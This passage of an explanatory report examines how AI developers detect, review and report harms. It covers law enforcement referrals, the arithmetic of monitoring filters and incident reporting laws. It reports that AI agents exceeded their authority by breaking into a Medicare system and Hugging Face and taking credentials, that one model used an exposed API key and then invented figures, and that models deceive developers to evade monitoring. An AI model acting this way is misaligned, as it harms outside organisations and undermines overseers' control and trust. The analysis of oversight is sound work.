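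The bill wouldn't require chatbot companies to notify the police. A company would have to disclose the criteria it uses, "if any," to decide when to notify them about a risk of death or serious injury, and report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. This is much closer to Geist's position than to Eby's. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

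The bill, which must also pass the Senate, was still before a House of Commons committee on November 19, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026). By then, Eby's party had lost the provincial election. Niki Sharma, the departing attorney general, called on the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit and to keep asking Ottawa for changes to the Criminal Code.

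The province is seeking the cost of recovering from the attack, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. In response, OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

OpenAI has been less willing to hand over records to British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner first asked in February about OpenAI's policies and Van Rootselaar's interactions with its products. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September requiring the company to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in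 its replies and whether those replies could influence behavior. Even if the commissioner wins in court, the investigation may not explain why OpenAI's leaders decided against referring the case to police.

### The first count of referrals

On October 30, OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. The total therefore can't show whether the new criteria increased the number of referrals, or how many were mistaken.

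OpenAI made about two such referrals a day. Even if it had only the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, that is one referral in three months for every four million users. In the first half of 2026, it sent about 700 reports a day to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, as the law requires. Large-scale reporting is therefore technically possible, but the two tasks differ. An abusive image can itself be evidence of a crime, whereas with a violent message someone usually has to guess what the writer will do.

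OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested in June, before the quarter OpenAI's count covers.

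He denies guilt through his lawyer, who says OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators could not tell whether the man or ChatGPT had raised the subject. A company that refers more cases on less evidence should at least send the whole conversation.

In the same post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end conversations with users who keep fixating on violence. It also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to including any particular figures. A count of referrals alone would omit cases like Van Rootselaar's. To judge the threshold for referral, outsiders would need to know how many in-depth investigations ended without one, and how many of those users OpenAI later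 learned had hurt someone.

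## Staff, tools and legal duties: why some data led to action and some did not

The warning about Jesse Van Rootselaar reached the stage of a debate over whether to call the police. Other warnings stopped at earlier stages. The table compares how far each one got and how long the company took to recognize that it had a problem.

| Case | First signal | Who or what read it | Time to recognition | Action | Step that failed |
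|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' unease, then users' complaints | Testers and the staff who approved the release | Three days after release | OpenAI withdrew the update | The decision to release |
| Three bugs in Claude, 2025 | Users' complaints | Anthropic's engineers | About three weeks before an investigation began | Anthropic fixed the bugs | Connecting complaints to recent changes |
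| ChatGPT users in crisis, 2025 | Strange emails to Sam Altman | Altman and his deputies | Months; OpenAI published rates after seven | OpenAI changed the model and began searching for distress | Choosing what to search for |
| Spam network found with Clio | Similar requests from many accounts | Clio, then staff | Not published | Anthropic removed the accounts | None known |
| Claude users' weakened judgment | A rise in rated conversations, steepest around June 2025 | AI judges | About half a year | Anthropic published the study and later added a feature for reflecting on use | Detection, because users liked the conversations |
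| ChatGPT's false promises of background work | Users' worsening mood | AI judges, then staff | Not published | No specific fix described | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol exceeding its instructions | Simulated coding tasks | AI judges | Before release | OpenAI released it and advised supervision | None clear; OpenAI accepted the risk |
| GTG-1002 | Suspicious account activity | Anthropic's investigators | Unknown, as the start date is unpublished | Anthropic banned accounts and warned targets | Early detection |
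| Tumbler Ridge | An automatic flag | Reviewers and other employees | Within the same month | OpenAI banned the account but didn't call the police | Referral, and finding the second account |

The companies held some record of every problem in the table, so a lack of data explains few of the failures. Warnings tended to lead to action when the people who read them had the power to act. Anthropic's investigators banned GTG-1002's accounts as they found them. OpenAI's testers could only describe their unease to colleagues who had good A/B test results. OpenAI's reviewers could ban Van Rootselaar, but company leaders reportedly decided whether to call the police.

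Data was also more likely to lead to action when finding the problem was already somebody's job. OpenAI and Anthropic both had staff looking for spammers and hackers, who break the companies' rules. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators had no instructions to look for users in distress. Anthropic's engineers had the job of fixing Claude and the power to do it, but they were slow because they lacked a tool for matching complaints to servers.

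These comparisons are biased in favor of the developers' own methods, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose which discoveries to publish, while journalists and lawyers exposed much of what went wrong with users in crisis and at Tumbler Ridge. If Anthropic's staff ever ignored a cluster that later proved serious, outsiders would probably not know.

### What the companies reveal about their capacity

OpenAI's descriptions of its review process contain no staffing figures. Its April 2026 account of how it handles violence says that trained personnel assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. A week later, its content moderation page said only that its team "may review" flagged content. The difference matters for staffing because reviewing every flag takes far more people than reviewing a few. Neither page includes the number of flags or bans.

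In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an international scheme in which developers describe their safety practices, OpenAI lists classifiers, rules, content review systems, and manual and automated analysis. This list of methods doesn't show how long a flag waits before someone reads it. Anthropic publishes totals of banned accounts, but these don't show how many people made the decisions or how many flags they dismissed. Neither company appears to publish the size of its review or investigation teams.

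The available staffing numbers come from single episodes. About a dozen employees discussed Van Rootselaar, and more than 170 clinicians advised OpenAI on its answers to people in distress, but neither group was a permanent team. News of reorganizations doesn't help much either. For example, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, but that team researched how to control future AI systems smarter than people, so its closure doesn't show whether OpenAI had more or fewer people reviewing flagged conversations.

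More is publicly known about computing power. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported OpenAI's estimate of how much computing its new monitoring required in August. On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its total computing power to improve its models' alignment. The two percentages probably have different bases, so adding them could be misleading.

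Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data on possible misalignment incidents. It had dedicated about 7,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, to the task. That is about $3 per GPU per hour, roughly what it costs to rent one, so the daily figure probably excludes staff salaries.

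No workforce could do this search by hand. If 1% of the 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) were English text, one person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 600,000 years to read it.

However, the search is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing ordinary chats. OpenAI ran it after agents in training and testing had broken into other organizations' systems, and nobody has shown that the 50 petabytes consist of users' conversations. At Clio's 2024 price of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day could use software to read and cluster them all for about $4,900 a day. For a large developer, it is harder to judge the cost of employing people to deal with what the software finds.

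### Whether a second filter can replace reviewers

The example service described at the beginning had 100 real cases of serious harm a day. An AI judge that kept 95% of the flagged real cases and 5% of the false alarms cut the number of reviewers it needed from 140 to eight, but also lowered recall from 90% to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). The service therefore missed 14 or 15 real cases a day instead of ten. A company might reasonably accept those extra misses, and then be tempted to add another filter.

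| Filters | Flags left | Real cases among them | Precision | People to read them | Real cases missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 140 | 10 |
| Classifier and AI judge | 586 | 86 | 15% | 8 | 14 or 15 |
| A third filter as good as the judge | 106 | 81 | 76% | 2 | 19 |
| A third filter that clears only half the remaining false alarms | 331 | 81 | 25% | 5 | 19 |

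The third filter performs as well as the judge only if it makes different mistakes. A harmless conversation that both a classifier and a judge have flagged probably looks a lot like a real case, and AI judges tend to share errors, so the last row is more realistic. In both versions, the company needs at most six fewer reviewers than it would without the third filter, and it misses another four real cases a day.

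Suppose each real case needs three more hours of work after someone has read the flag, such as tracing other accounts or finding out why the model answered as it did. The classifier alone leaves 90 real cases, which need 45 investigators in addition to the 140 reviewers. Adding the judge leaves 86 real cases, which need 43 investigators. The total staff falls from 185 to 51. Almost all of that saving comes from reading fewer false alarms, because a filter can reduce the work on real cases only by missing some of them.

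The 51 also don't include anyone to check the judge. It discards about 9,500 flags a day, of which four or five are real. Staff would have to read about 42,000 randomly chosen discarded flags to find 20 of its mistakes, which would take one person more than two years. A faster method is to give the judge 400 cases that people have already confirmed and count how many it keeps. If it keeps 95%, the margin of error is about two percentage points. But the company already knew how to find the confirmed cases, so the test may overestimate how well the judge handles a new kind of harm.

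Someone also has to decide what the filters should look for. Clio can help find candidates, but a person has to recognize that a cluster of grateful, dependent users might be a problem. OpenAI would have needed someone to make that judgment in early 2025 even if its filters had had better precision or recall.

Developers also need people to decide what to do when the facts are clear but the right response isn't. A better automated judge might have scored Van Rootselaar's conversations more accurately, but someone would still have had to weigh a possible attack against an unnecessary police visit. Someone must also decide whether to launch a model that pleases users but does badly with testers. A better tool would help staff recognize the problem sooner, but they would still need the authority to delay the launch.

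### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's record of an intrusion into an Australian government system went unread for weeks, and the company delayed reporting the intrusion after reading it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on September 10, which was 12 weeks after the intrusion.

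The agent was not serving a user. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incident happened "during internal training and evaluation." According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the company's statement, OpenAI never intended to release the experimental model, which lacked some of the safeguards of public products.

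Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI meant it to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI has found no evidence that it opened anyone's medical records.

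OpenAI therefore could not have learned of this episode from ChatGPT's users, because no customer had received a bad answer to rate thumbs-down and no ChatGPT conversation contained evidence of it. The argument that companies must release their models to discover what goes wrong does not cover this case, in which an unreleased model affected people outside the company.

For about eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI recognized what the logs contained. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, during a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It had some reason to look earlier. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September under a new framework for reporting misalignment. In one, which OpenAI discovered on May 25, a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed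 API key and used it without permission. When the model still couldn't get the figures, it made some up.

That was more than three weeks before the Medicare intrusion, and the pattern was much the same, with an ordinary question leading to an unauthorized search for a missing number. The date of discovery doesn't show how many people at OpenAI knew about the incident or whether they thought it was isolated. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI also later wrote of the Hugging Face break-in that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

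OpenAI took about four more weeks to tell Australia about the intrusion after discovering it, and better detection would not have shortened that delay. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. They sent an email to a publicly available address. Kwon now thinks it is better to tell people even when the information is incomplete.

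Waiting for facts is often sensible, because a false alarm can waste a government's time and damage a company's reputation. But here the affected agency had little chance of discovering the intrusion by itself. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The agency also had logs that OpenAI lacked, so an early warning could have helped both work out what had happened.

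OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the June activity and paged staff for urgent review. This claim has some support. According to KBC, an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in an unintended way, which allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. But we can't tell from one quick report how many incidents the alarm misses. OpenAI is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents.

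Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that the company had also reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face break-in and found no unauthorized access to Australian government systems. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's recall, the share of such incidents it would detect. If recall was 50%, the search had an even chance of missing a single incident.

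### What the law requires

Kwon and Orr said their companies would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia was considering. California, New York and the European Union already have reporting laws, which mostly cover the developers of the most capable models and differ in what counts as an incident.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
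| Duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| What developers report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | The Act: "without undue delay." The code: two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The state Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

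California's SB 53 sets a high bar for what counts as a critical safety incident. The term includes unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or bodily injury. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk," which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes an exception for information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

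The remaining category in SB 53 does not require an injury. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer that finds a model hiding its mistakes must therefore decide whether the behavior is serious enough to report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The law's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The state will publish anonymized, combined information each year from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Large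 developers also confidentially report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use through a separate channel, according to a legislative summary provided by Sidley.

The EU's definition covers smaller harms. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning the most capable ones, to track, document and report such incidents.

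OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for the other harms. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

Few of the cases in the first table would clearly have triggered these duties, even if the laws had applied then and there. The Medicare intrusion is a plain example of a model exceeding its authority, but it apparently injured nobody, so it probably falls outside California's definition. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, far fewer than California's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could count in Europe, where one death is enough, but the company would have to accept that its model was involved.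 Neither definition covers an update that makes a model sycophantic and leaves many people slightly worse informed.

### Whether a reporting duty rewards looking

In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company breaks the law if it hides an incident it has found, but it can avoid the deadline by never searching its logs. A law requiring OpenAI to report users in crisis would have given it the same incentive not to look in the spring of 2025, because it could have avoided the duty by continuing not to count them.

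Developers also have a financial reason not to look for safety problems. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI's misalignment review costs every two days. A developer that considered only these two amounts would spend little on looking for problems, especially if each discovery also gave plaintiffs new evidence.

Developers have other reasons to search their records for incidents. An outsider may find an incident first, and a company that ignored its own records then looks worse than one that reported promptly. SB 53 makes outside discovery more likely by letting the public report incidents to the state and by protecting employees who raise concerns about serious dangers. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. This creates some duty to search, although each company decides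 how thoroughly.

The EU's rules come closer to requiring a search, because Article 55 requires companies to keep track of incidents as well as report them. Under the code of practice, companies should also look at sources outside their own logs, such as police and media reports, and make it easier for users and business customers to report problems. But companies that rely on outside sources tend to learn of an incident only after it has hurt someone. OpenAI, for example, found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public.

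Regulators who want to demand a better search lack an agreed standard for one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research literature to learn how organizations monitor AI systems after release. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), proposes categories of monitoring and lists gaps, barriers and open questions. It also quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods. Because practitioners themselves still needed this guidance, lawmakers would have had trouble writing detailed rules.

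A regulator could still require developers to publish a few basic facts, such as what share of conversations they search, which harms they search for, how many people review the results, and how often their filters miss confirmed cases. It could also test the search by having an outside examiner plant 100 invented incidents in a developer's logs, without telling the review team, and count how many the team found and how long it took. A report of no real incidents would be much less reassuring if the team had found 60 of the planted ones than if it had found 95.
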